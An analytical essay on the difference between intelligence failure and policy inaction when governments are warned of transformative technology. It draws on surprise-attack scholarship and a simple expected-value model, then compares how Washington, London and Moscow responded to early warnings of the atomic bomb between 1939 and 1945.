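# Intelligence failure and policy inaction in advance warning of transformative technology

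## What counts as an intelligence failure and what counts as policy inaction

A transformative technology changes the balance of power, the economy or human safety on a large scale. The atomic bomb is the clearest example, and satellites, genetic engineering, quantum computers and artificial intelligence arguably qualify too. A government can be unprepared for such a technology because of an intelligence failure or policy inaction. In an intelligence failure, the breakthrough happens in secret, or before the press, the public and politicians discuss the subject widely, and nobody tells the country's leaders in time. Policy inaction occurs when leaders receive a correct warning but do not act.

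The remedies for intelligence failure and policy inaction have little in common. More spies, or closer contact with frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time), will not help a cabinet that already has the right report but does not act on it. Anyone trying to learn from a past surprise therefore has to find out who knew what, and when.

Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of surprise attacks, especially Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and the attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. The central term is "warning", which means a judgement, delivered to someone able to act, that a serious development is coming or has happened.

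### From detection to action

Thomas Mahnken, a scholar of strategy, divides the process between an event and a government's response into four parts, which *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) sets out: an intelligence service observes an adversary's action or misses it; analysts interpret the evidence correctly or incorrectly; decision-makers choose to act or not; and what they do is correct or mistaken. A slightly finer division into detection, interpretation, communication, belief, decision and action is useful because reports also get lost on their way to decision-makers, and because a leader may believe a report and still not decide.

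Detection fails when nobody collects the evidence. American agencies collected too little on North Korea before it attacked the South in June 1950. In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo attributes this neglect mainly to a belief that no attack would come. So the later links in the chain also affect the earlier ones, since what people at the end think possible determines where collectors look.

In 1973, Israeli analysts misinterpreted the signs that Egypt was about to attack. They expected Egypt to open any war by bombing Israeli airfields, as Egyptian doctrine required, so they watched its air force. But Egypt had dropped that plan and meant to send ground forces across the Suez Canal. It had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so a troop surge there looked routine. Two days before the attack, it announced the release of 20,000 reservists. According to Copple, the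 analysts judged all this against "the Concept", an informal checklist under which Egypt would not fight until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack.

Correct intelligence may still not be acted on because it is poorly communicated. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes one such case from the 2016 US election. Dutch intelligence broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and alerted the US National Security Agency in 2015. The agency told the FBI that summer. In September, an FBI agent called the switchboard of the Democratic National Committee, one of the group's targets, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails in July.

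A warning can fail because the right person hears it but discounts it, often because of who brings it. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European Union colleagues for months before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, but other officials dismissed them as hawks. People who believe a warning can still fail to decide what to do about it. According to a US Senate committee, Obama administration officials took Russia's 2016 operation seriously and debated courses of action but did not truly choose one.

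The last step is action, where the most common problem is delay. Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, but it issued only a partial call-up on the morning of the day the war began. This was the right kind of response, but it came too late to be effective. Ikani adopts the political scientist James Wirtz's idea that every warning has a critical point after which it loses value, because defences take time to mobilise. Comparing two intervals shows whether a response comes in time. Lead time runs from the first usable warning to the moment the technology takes effect. The warning-response gap runs from when leaders receive a correct warning to when they respond adequately. If this gap is longer than the lead time that remains, the response comes too late for the warning to help.

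### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning gives leaders notice that something is likely within months or years, without a date or an exact form. Tactical warning is specific enough in time and form to act on at once. In 1945 Japan's army in Manchuria had strategic warning but no tactical warning. Grabo recounts that the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months and correctly concluded that these forces would be ready at any time after 1 August, but had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8–9 August. Similarly, before Sputnik in 1957, American officials knew that a Soviet satellite was coming but did not know the day.

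Writers do not use the two terms consistently. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found that some separate them by the rank of the recipient, others by the nature of the threat or the resources available to meet it. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two leading scholars of the subject, give strategic warning a horizon of six months to two years, which is short for warning about a technology. Proctor would drop both terms. They are still useful in the plain sense given above, because a government can do quite different things with a vague warning than with a precise one.

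Grabo denied that vague warning becomes precise as the event approaches. The preparations that an outsider can see, such as large troop movements, come weeks or months ahead, while final orders and staff conferences leave little trace. Dates also change. In a study she cites of 162 planned operations, about 44 per cent began late and 5 per cent early. A government that insists on knowing the date may be asking for something the other side has not yet settled. Professionals also disagree about what sign would be sufficient. Copple attended a planning session in which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes over the meaning of "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

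### Whose failure it is

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a 2024 volume of sixteen case studies edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, treats warning as the joint work of intelligence services and policymakers and classifies failures by which of them was at fault. Proctor (2025) describes the scheme in a review of the same title. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect and communicate a threat. In a Type B failure, policymakers fail to act on the warning. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came sooner than American analysts expected, which was a Type A failure. Type A failures occur at the detection, interpretation and communication stages of the chain, and Type B failures occur at the belief, decision and action stages.

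Writers disagree about whether a warning must persuade to count as a success. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly told his intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Most of the writers Proctor surveys in his monograph likewise hold that a warning succeeds only if it persuades. A handbook of the US Defense Department's warning network sets a lower bar, under which a successful warning enables a decision, even a decision not to act. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, rejects Kissinger's complaint. He argues that leaders are free to disregard intelligence and that an analyst who keeps pressing them comes close to advocating a policy, so it is unclear how the leaders' failure to act could be a failure of intelligence.

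Gomez also shows how uninformative the everyday label is, with two examples that count as both successes and failures by the usual standards. In 1990, an American estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up violently, but it had no apparent effect on policy. In 1962, another estimate wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba, but it also advised continued surveillance, and American intelligence then found the missiles.

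The cleanest distinction is to use "intelligence failure" for the failure to detect a development or to tell decision-makers about it, and "policy inaction" for the failure of decision-makers to act on a correct warning they received. The awkward case is a report that reached the right person but was so hedged or so deeply buried that no reasonable reader would have taken it for a warning. That is a failure of communication, so it belongs under Type A.

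Ikani objects to any sorting of warnings into successes and failures. She argues that people apply these labels afterwards, based on how things turned out, and that the labels can lead to the wrong reforms. If analysts saw the danger and reported it well but ministers ignored them, calling the whole process a failure may lead to a reform of the analysts. Her scheme grades a warning separately on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is whether the judgement was accurate and timely, the process dimension is whether it reached the people who could act, and the political dimension is whether those people were receptive. Each has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure. She grades three cases as follows.

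| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the US election of 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before the annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades are one scholar's judgements from public records, and she chose the cases to illustrate her scheme, so they can't establish how often each dimension fails. The grades do show that a single verdict on 2016 would leave out most of what happened. Her scheme mostly refines the Norwegian one. Her analytical and process dimensions together make up Type A, her political dimension is Type B, and she adds degrees to these categories. She also judges a warning's quality separately from its outcome, so she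 counts the American warnings of early 2022 about Ukraine as a success even though Russia invaded.

### Why warnings fail

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the field its basic terms: signals, which are evidence of the real development, and noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American officers had several signals in late 1941. The US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November, Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, the Japanese fleet changed its radio call signs, and at 7:02 on the morning of the attack an Army radar on Oahu picked up the approaching aircraft. But each could be interpreted another way. Navy analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to strike Malaya, the carriers' radio silence suggested that they were still in home waters, and the officer on duty took the radar echo for American bombers due from the mainland. The signals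 are easy to pick out in hindsight, but before the event, collecting more reports adds both signals and noise, so it is at best a partial remedy. Wohlstetter concluded, in a passage Gomez quotes, that people have to accept uncertainty and learn to live with it.

Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms fade once the shock that prompted them has passed. He attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Because analysis and decision constantly affect each other, he considers intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure. If that were strictly true, the Type A and Type B scheme would not work. The Korean case, where disbelief left intelligence collectors short of resources, supports his view. But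 the scheme only requires establishing whether a particular warning reached a particular official, which is usually possible.

Betts also claims that each remedy creates new problems as it solves old ones. A service that always reports the worst case will raise more alarms, most of them false, and false alarms reduce its credibility. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, found that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, even when he was right. Giving every department its say strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and leaves a leader who is not an expert to judge between people who are. Reorganisation is no better a remedy. After the 1973 war, the scholar Avi Shlaim discussed six proposals for rebuilding Israeli intelligence. Betts matched each of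 them to something the United States already had, and the American agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

In a later book Betts turned this into advice for politicians. According to the CIA's review of the book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, they cannot insist on both many opinions and a single agreed line, or demand analysis that is both honest about a complex world and unambiguous. The review in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) concludes that reform should proceed in small steps, because nobody can improve one part of the system without some damage to another. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work that still drives research, which is that great failures happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand.

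Alexander George and Jane Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) examines the later steps in the chain from warning to response. It focuses on slow crises that outsiders might still prevent, for which early warning is necessary but not sufficient. The phrase "warning-response gap" comes from this work and refers to policymakers' tendency to disregard early warnings. Measuring the gap as a length of time is only a way to quantify that tendency. Policymakers disregard warnings because the warnings may be inaccurate, the response is certain to have drawbacks, and people prefer things as they are. In 1973, for example, Israeli leaders feared that mobilising would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria into preparing for the war it was meant to guard against.

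Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) argues that attacks are prevented by detailed tactical warning and leaders who are receptive to it, not by the additional and better strategic warning that politicians tend to call for after a surprise. Proctor notes in his review that none of the sixteen cases in the Norwegian volume contradicts Dahl, though one limits the claim. When a buyer with Russian connections tried to acquire Bergen AS, a Norwegian company with critical technology, the government could act on specific warnings because earlier, general warnings about such purchases had led it to put a law in place. Dahl's evidence comes from plots and attacks, which an arrest or alert can stop at short notice. Statutes, budgets and technical standards take longer to prepare, so they will usually not be ready if the warning comes only once it is precise.

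### Why a new technology is harder

Military analysts define a threat as a capability combined with hostile intent, but a new technology may involve no hostile intent. Its developers may be pursuing a scientific result or a profit, and they may not know what others will do with it. There may also be no date to warn of, because nobody schedules a discovery and its effects can build up over years, so tactical warning in the strict sense may never be available.

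There may also be no precedent. Warning analysts rely heavily on indicators, which are observable events that must happen, or very probably will, before an attack. Proctor's monograph lists validity, reliability and stability among the qualities of a good indicator, and analysts need earlier cases to establish those. The first device of its kind has no earlier cases, and the most similar case can mislead. In 2018 a British national risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. British planners prepared for influenza, but Covid-19 spread more readily from people without symptoms, and no antiviral treatments were available when it emerged.

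The missing date also makes it harder to identify a false alarm, a warning of something that does not happen or does not exist. If an army has not attacked by the named day, the warning was clearly wrong or at least premature, but a technology that has not arrived may be either impossible or just late. Forecasters who give no date can therefore go decades without being proved wrong, and leaders have no simple way to tell which of them will eventually be right.

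### When inaction is reasonable

Leaders are sometimes right to do nothing, either because no response would help or because the response would do more harm than the danger. Most alarms about rare events are also false, even when good analysts raise them. In Ikani's scheme, a government that considers a warning and dismisses it on the merits has handled it properly.

Suppose, for example, that an agency receives 1,000 reports of foreign breakthroughs, of which 10 are real. It raises an alarm on 80 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the 990 false ones, which makes 8 true alarms and 49.5 false ones. Only about 14 per cent of the alarms are therefore true. Catching every real breakthrough would raise that share only to 17 per cent, while halving the rate of mistaken alarms would raise it to 24 per cent. Most of the alarms a leader receives are false because real breakthroughs are so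 rare.

Repeated warnings of attacks that don't come make people disbelieve later warnings. For at least a year before June 1950, Grabo writes, about one report a month named a date for a North Korean attack. Hitler is said to have postponed his offensive in the west 29 times. An officer in German intelligence gave the Dutch the correct date nearly every time, but they ignored the last warning. Always predicting that war won't come produces a record that makes the forecaster seem better than he is. Betts repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming and was wrong only twice.

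A low probability does not settle the matter, however. A simple rule compares what action would save with what it would cost:

*act if* probability × share of the loss averted × loss > cost

Suppose the loss is 100, acting costs 5 in the same units, and prompt action averts half the loss. If the probability of the loss is 14 per cent, acting saves an average of 0.14 × 0.5 × 100 = 7, which is more than 5, so the leader should act even though the alarm is probably false. On these figures, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. For an unprecedented technology, however, nobody can estimate the probability from past frequencies, and the size of the loss is also a guess. A large enough guess will justify almost any action. If the loss is 10,000, for example, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. The rule is therefore much more useful for showing which assumptions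 an argument depends on than for settling the argument.

Now suppose the leader waits, and the delay halves the share of the loss that action can still avert, from a half to a quarter. Acting would then save 0.14 × 0.25 × 100 = 3.5, which is less than 5, so the same leader with the same alarm should now do nothing, but only because of the earlier delay.

Waiting looks better if it provides information. Suppose the delay allows a second, independent check with the same error rates as the first. About 72 per cent of alarms that pass both checks are true, and acting on one, even late, saves 18 at a cost of 5. But only about 15 per cent of alarms pass the second check, so waiting gains an average of about 2 per alarm, almost the same as acting at once. If the check takes long enough to cut the share averted from a quarter to a fifth, the gain from waiting falls to about 1.5, and the leader does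 better to act on the first alarm.

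## The atomic bomb in Washington, London and Moscow, 1939–1945

After physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, scientists in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union drew on the same published physics to warn officials that a uranium bomb might be possible. Each government had to choose between acting on a first warning and waiting for better evidence. Britain had a committee at work within weeks of a warning. The United States took 27 months to go from a warning in the president's office to a full programme, and the Soviet Union took four and a half years from an early written warning.

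### Fission and the attempt to keep it secret

In the early 1930s most experts would have told a minister that atomic energy was no cause for concern. Physicists split nuclei by firing protons or alpha particles at them, but only about one particle in a million hit a nucleus, because both carry a positive charge and repel each other. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed hopes of practical atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Einstein and Niels Bohr were equally doubtful, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history for the US Department of Energy. In 1934 Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons, which reach the nucleus easily because they have no charge, and split it without realising.

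Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to England, secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Katja Grace, whose study is summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but it achieved neither aim.

Just before Christmas 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two radiochemists in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron breaks into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a refugee from Nazism, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission also releases neutrons, usually two. If these split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, they start a chain reaction, which produces heat if it is controlled and an explosion if it is not.

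Bohr brought the news of fission to the United States in January 1939. By October, physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on it, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, and articles about a possible bomb had appeared in American newspapers and magazines. Any government could learn the principle from these publications without using spies.

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes one group's concerted attempt in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. Most of the group were refugees or immigrants. The US government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (reproduced by Atomic Archive), explains that American-born physicists were so unused to thinking of their science as a weapon that they hardly knew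 what needed doing.

Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, favoured publication but agreed to abide by the majority. The group then won over Bohr and the leading American and British physicists. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He published a paper on the number of neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow. MIRI holds that this paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. That probably overstates its influence, since the Berlin result was already public and other laboratories had confirmed it. But his refusal wrecked the agreement, and physicists went on publishing freely for about another year.

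American journals began to withhold papers in the spring of 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee that April. Editors sent him doubtful papers, and he passed them to a small panel and reported its opinion. Participation was voluntary, yet 237 journals had joined within a year. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* published Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's paper on element 93, an isotope of which decays into plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb.

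### Washington: a quick committee and a slow programme

In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia made the first approach to the American government, telephoning the Navy Department to arrange for Fermi to meet its representatives. They expressed interest and asked Fermi to keep them informed, but almost nothing came of the meeting. No intelligence service was watching for this kind of danger, so scientists with a warning had to find someone who could act on it themselves. Houghton (2013), in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes scientific intelligence as an entirely new field in the 1940s.

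Szilard approached Roosevelt through Einstein because, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* points out, the president knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. Szilard also thought that most scientists were too afraid of looking foolish to raise such an alarm. In the letter that Szilard helped him draft in August 1939, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, agreed to deliver the letter and wanted to do so in person, but war broke out in Europe and he did not see the president until 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about where the money would come from, but by breakfast the next day he was persuaded. In the version given in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee*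 (2017), he told his aide, General Edwin Watson, "This requires action!"

The Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its report of 1 November mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first grant, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, followed in February 1940.

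The money was for an experiment by Fermi and Szilard, who hoped to build a "pile" of natural uranium and graphite. The graphite would slow the neutrons, making them more likely to split other nuclei. A pile might drive a ship, but it was far too big for a bomb, and a chain reaction with slow neutrons might blow the metal apart before much of it had split. A bomb needed fast neutrons and the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nobody knew whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had enough of it to find out. A single mass spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

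So the committee backed the experiment that physicists could do, although it bore more on power than on weapons. By its meeting of 28 April 1940, the members knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and they had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Most seem to have thought the work should go faster. But they recommended nothing definite, because a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was due soon. In June a group of advisers proposed experiments costing about $140,000. Columbia signed a contract for $40,000 in November. Until then the whole programme had spent about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium.

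In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded Roosevelt in under ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee, which took over Briggs's committee. To protect secrecy, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded Szilard and the others who had raised the alarm, though Breit still consulted two of them, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000. The radar research budget at one laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was several million dollars.

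By early 1941 the scientists were losing patience. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for faster work. His colleague Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium there in February. Karl Compton, a physicist on Bush's committee, warned Bush that Briggs was moving too slowly and that the British were ahead, though he thought their scientists were fewer and less able. Bush asked for an outside review.

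The National Academy of Sciences committee, led by Karl Compton's brother Arthur, reported on 17 May. It called for six months of intensified effort because the United States "must not risk" letting an enemy use fission first, but conceded that the results might show that the work no longer justified the use of scarce physicists. Fermi gave his own pile an even chance of success. The committee wrote that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945" and discussed them only in terms of slow neutrons. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would matter in a war that the United States might soon enter, and the report did not settle that question. In a second report, on 11 July, the committee again promised no immediate applications.

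The forecast date was right, since the first bomb exploded in July 1945, but the reviewers had reached it partly through mistaken physics. Because they predicted that a bomb was four years away, Bush had little reason to hurry.

### London: ten kilograms

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, wrote a memorandum on what would happen in a lump of separated uranium-235, a question that Briggs's committee had not asked. They concluded that a bomb was feasible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* relates that they also considered its military and moral consequences. They called the weapon practically irresistible, but thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because its radioactivity would kill large numbers of civilians. They had no evidence of a German project, but they thought Germany might well be building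 a bomb, since all the necessary data were in print, and that Britain needed one as a counter-threat.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in Birmingham, checked the memorandum and sent it to London. The body that examined it, later known as the MAUD Committee, first met on 10 April 1940 and soon agreed on a research programme on isotope separation and fast fission. Its name came from a misread telegram, which gave news of Bohr and asked the recipient to inform "Cockcroft and Maud Ray Kent". The physicist John Cockcroft took the last three words for an anagram of "radium taken", which fitted other reports that the Germans were collecting radium. Maud Ray was a governess who lived in Kent and had taught Bohr's son English.

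The conclusions of the committee's July 1941 report depended on the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed to sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus, and the reaction dies out. A critical mass of many tons would have made a bomb impossible to carry and separating enough uranium-235 hopeless. The committee estimated it at ten kilograms, provided that the uranium-235 was pure enough, and concluded that fast neutrons would sustain the reaction. It judged that existing aircraft could carry a bomb of that size and that Britain could have one in about two years. To obtain the uranium-235, it recommended gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter isotope passes through slightly more readily.

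According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British report persuaded Washington because it contained specific plans from a distinguished group whom Bush and the president trusted. The British expected a bomb about two years too early, and this error made action look more worthwhile than the American reviewers' more accurate estimate had.

### Briggs's safe

A well-known story explains why this report was slow to have an effect in the United States. The British had sent their minutes and reports to Briggs and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to consult about radar, and called on Briggs. He later recalled that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then went to a committee meeting, where Samuel Allison, a new member,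 remembered him telling them to drop power plants and concentrate on a bomb, which would cost $25 million that Britain did not have. Oliphant went on to see Lawrence, Bush, Fermi and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had taken over the National Defense Research Committee from Bush. The museum credits Oliphant with pushing the American effort "over the top".

Briggs kept the MAUD material from his own committee, but the news still reached people able to act on it. The London office of Bush's committee sent him a draft of the MAUD report in July, several days after the disappointing review of 11 July and about six weeks before Oliphant landed. The Smyth Report records that Bush and Conant saw the draft informally that summer, though the official copy arrived only on 3 October. Briggs's silence was still a failure of communication, because the members of his committee were the people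 best able to judge the calculation. American contact with the MAUD Committee went back to the autumn of 1940. If Briggs had been receiving its minutes since then, his committee may have spent months on slow-neutron piles while he had evidence for a fast-neutron bomb.

Bush and Conant had the draft but may not have believed it. In September, at a celebration at the University of Chicago, Lawrence and Arthur Compton pressed Conant to support a bomb project. Conant replied, as quoted in the same museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), that he had been urging Bush to shelve uranium for the duration of the war, but that if a weapon was possible, "we must do it first." Lawrence had by then heard the British case from Oliphant, so Oliphant's visit probably did more to overcome disbelief than to deliver information. It is hard to say how much the visit sped up the project, because Bush had begun to strengthen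 the uranium programme after reading the draft, and he went to the president only six days after the official report arrived.

Oliphant discussed the report with Lawrence in front of Robert Oppenheimer, who knew nothing of the bomb project. Conant complained to Bush that this did not help secrecy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Oliphant's disclosure to Lawrence also weakened a check that Bush was relying on. Bush asked the Academy's reviewers for a third report, partly to test the British results. The reviewers did not see the British document, so the Smyth Report treats the two evaluations as independent. But Lawrence sat on the reviewing committee, and Oliphant had already told him the British conclusions.

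### The decisions of October 1941 to January 1942

On 9 October, without waiting for the third review, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace what the British had found, what a bomb might cost and how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt told him to pursue research as fast as possible and find out the cost, but not to start production without permission. He also limited policy-making to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff.

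Arthur Compton's committee reported on 6 November that a critical mass of 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Even the upper figure for the mass allowed for a weapon. Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. On 6 December, according to the Smyth Report, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the uranium section. The decision to expand came before the attack on Pearl Harbor the next day, which brought money and urgency. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. In March, when Bush told him that a bomb was possible in 1944, he replied that time was "very much of the essence".

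### Moscow: good intelligence and no urgency

Soviet physicists were working on the same problem. In 1940 Igor Kurchatov, Georgy Flerov and two colleagues sent the Academy of Sciences a plan for research on a uranium chain reaction. That year Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak also discovered that uranium can split spontaneously. The military received a direct warning early in 1941. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, told Marshal Timoshenko that uranium-235, or natural uranium enriched with it, could sustain a chain reaction and release a great deal of energy in a short time, and asked for organised work on military uses.

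The army's chemical defence agency sent Maslov's proposals, written with colleagues at a physics institute in Ukraine, to the Radium Institute for an expert opinion. The institute replied on 17 April 1941 that practical use of fission energy was "a more or less distant prospect" (*Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941, Wilson Center). Fermi had said much the same two years earlier. Germany invaded the Soviet Union two months after the institute's reply, and the Soviet research stalled.

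Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb from British discussions of the MAUD report, which would date the crucial reports to the second half of 1941. They went to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria thought it more than likely that the British and Americans were trying to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Material from John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in Britain, and later from someone inside the British project reduced his doubts. Even after the leadership decided in 1942 to explore building a bomb, Beria told the scientists that if the material proved to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars!"

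The Soviet physicist Flerov also concluded, without information from spies, that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to a biographical note in Scientific Russia, he got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared. Szilard had wanted such papers withheld to keep Germany from learning about fission, but their absence led Flerov to suspect secret work.

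Flerov's inference was correct, but the evidence was weaker than the story suggests. American physicists were leaving their laboratories for radar and other war work, which soon reduced the number of fission papers to almost nothing even without censorship. That alone could have explained the gap in the journals. Flerov was convinced because he knew the subject well enough to know who should have been publishing. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb but received no reply. He then wrote to Stalin that if the West got the bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work. The museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, so it can't confidently be counted as a warning that reached the leadership.

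Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, under pressure from both scientists and spies. The army released Flerov for it in 1943. Kurchatov, its scientific director, read the espionage reports and passed what he learned to his colleagues as suggestions for research, which they then carried out independently. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*, said that Kurchatov checked his team's results against the American material and also judged whether that material contained planted falsehoods. This was a sensible way to handle secret reports of uncertain quality, and each result the physicists confirmed should have weakened Beria's objection.

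The Soviet leadership did not act on the intelligence by committing money and people. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that the Western effort was on a scale never seen in the history of science, while the position at home "remains completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). Ten months later, Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were well informed that the Americans were about to test a bomb but still felt no urgency, according to an account of David Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). One intelligence officer attributed this to Beria's suspicion, from the beginning, that the reports were disinformation. His service had reason to blame its chief, but his explanation fits what Beria told the scientists. The full Soviet effort began only after the United States destroyed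 Hiroshima in August 1945.

### Comparing the delays

The table shows the number of months from each warning. For Washington and Moscow, this number varies considerably depending on which warning is used as the starting point. The second Soviet row is based on the assumption that espionage about the MAUD report began between July and December 1941.

| Warning | Received | First step | Full commitment | Months to first step | Months to full commitment |
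|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: Einstein's letter | 11 October 1939 | Uranium Committee meets, 21 October 1939 | 19 January 1942 | Under 1 | 27 |
| Washington: draft MAUD report | Mid-July 1941 | Roosevelt approves wider research, 9 October 1941 | 19 January 1942 | 3 | 6 |
| London: Frisch–Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | MAUD Committee meets, 10 April 1940 | None alone; joined the American project | About 1 | None |
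| Moscow: Maslov's letter | February 1941 | Small programme, late 1942 or early 1943 | August 1945 | 20–25 | 54 |
| Moscow: espionage reports | Second half of 1941 | Small programme, late 1942 or early 1943 | August 1945 | 10–20 | 44–49 |

Washington has a good defence for the early part of its delay. Einstein's letter was a strategic warning that gave no design, quantity or date. Nobody had shown which uranium isotope mattered until March 1940, and plutonium was unknown until 1941. If Roosevelt had ordered factories in October 1939, he would not have known what to build. Those factories would also have competed for scientists with radar, which was certain to be useful in the war.

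This defence does not excuse the way Washington waited. A few hundred thousand dollars would have bought a good deal of information in 1940. The committee set up in response to Einstein's letter waited for a measurement on carbon, took months to pay for the next experiments and left the fast-neutron question to the British, who answered it by calculation from data that the Americans also had. The avoidable delay was therefore at most about 22 months, from the spring of 1940 to January 1942, and probably less, since a faster programme would still have met the same engineering problems. The president had responded promptly to the letter, but on too small a scale to settle anything. MIRI concludes that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

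The British government acted quickly, partly because it had more to lose and partly because its first warning contained a calculation that other physicists could check. But Britain could not pay for a full programme while fighting for its survival, and its response was adequate only because a richer ally, the United States, could act on the same report. Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to the Manhattan Project.

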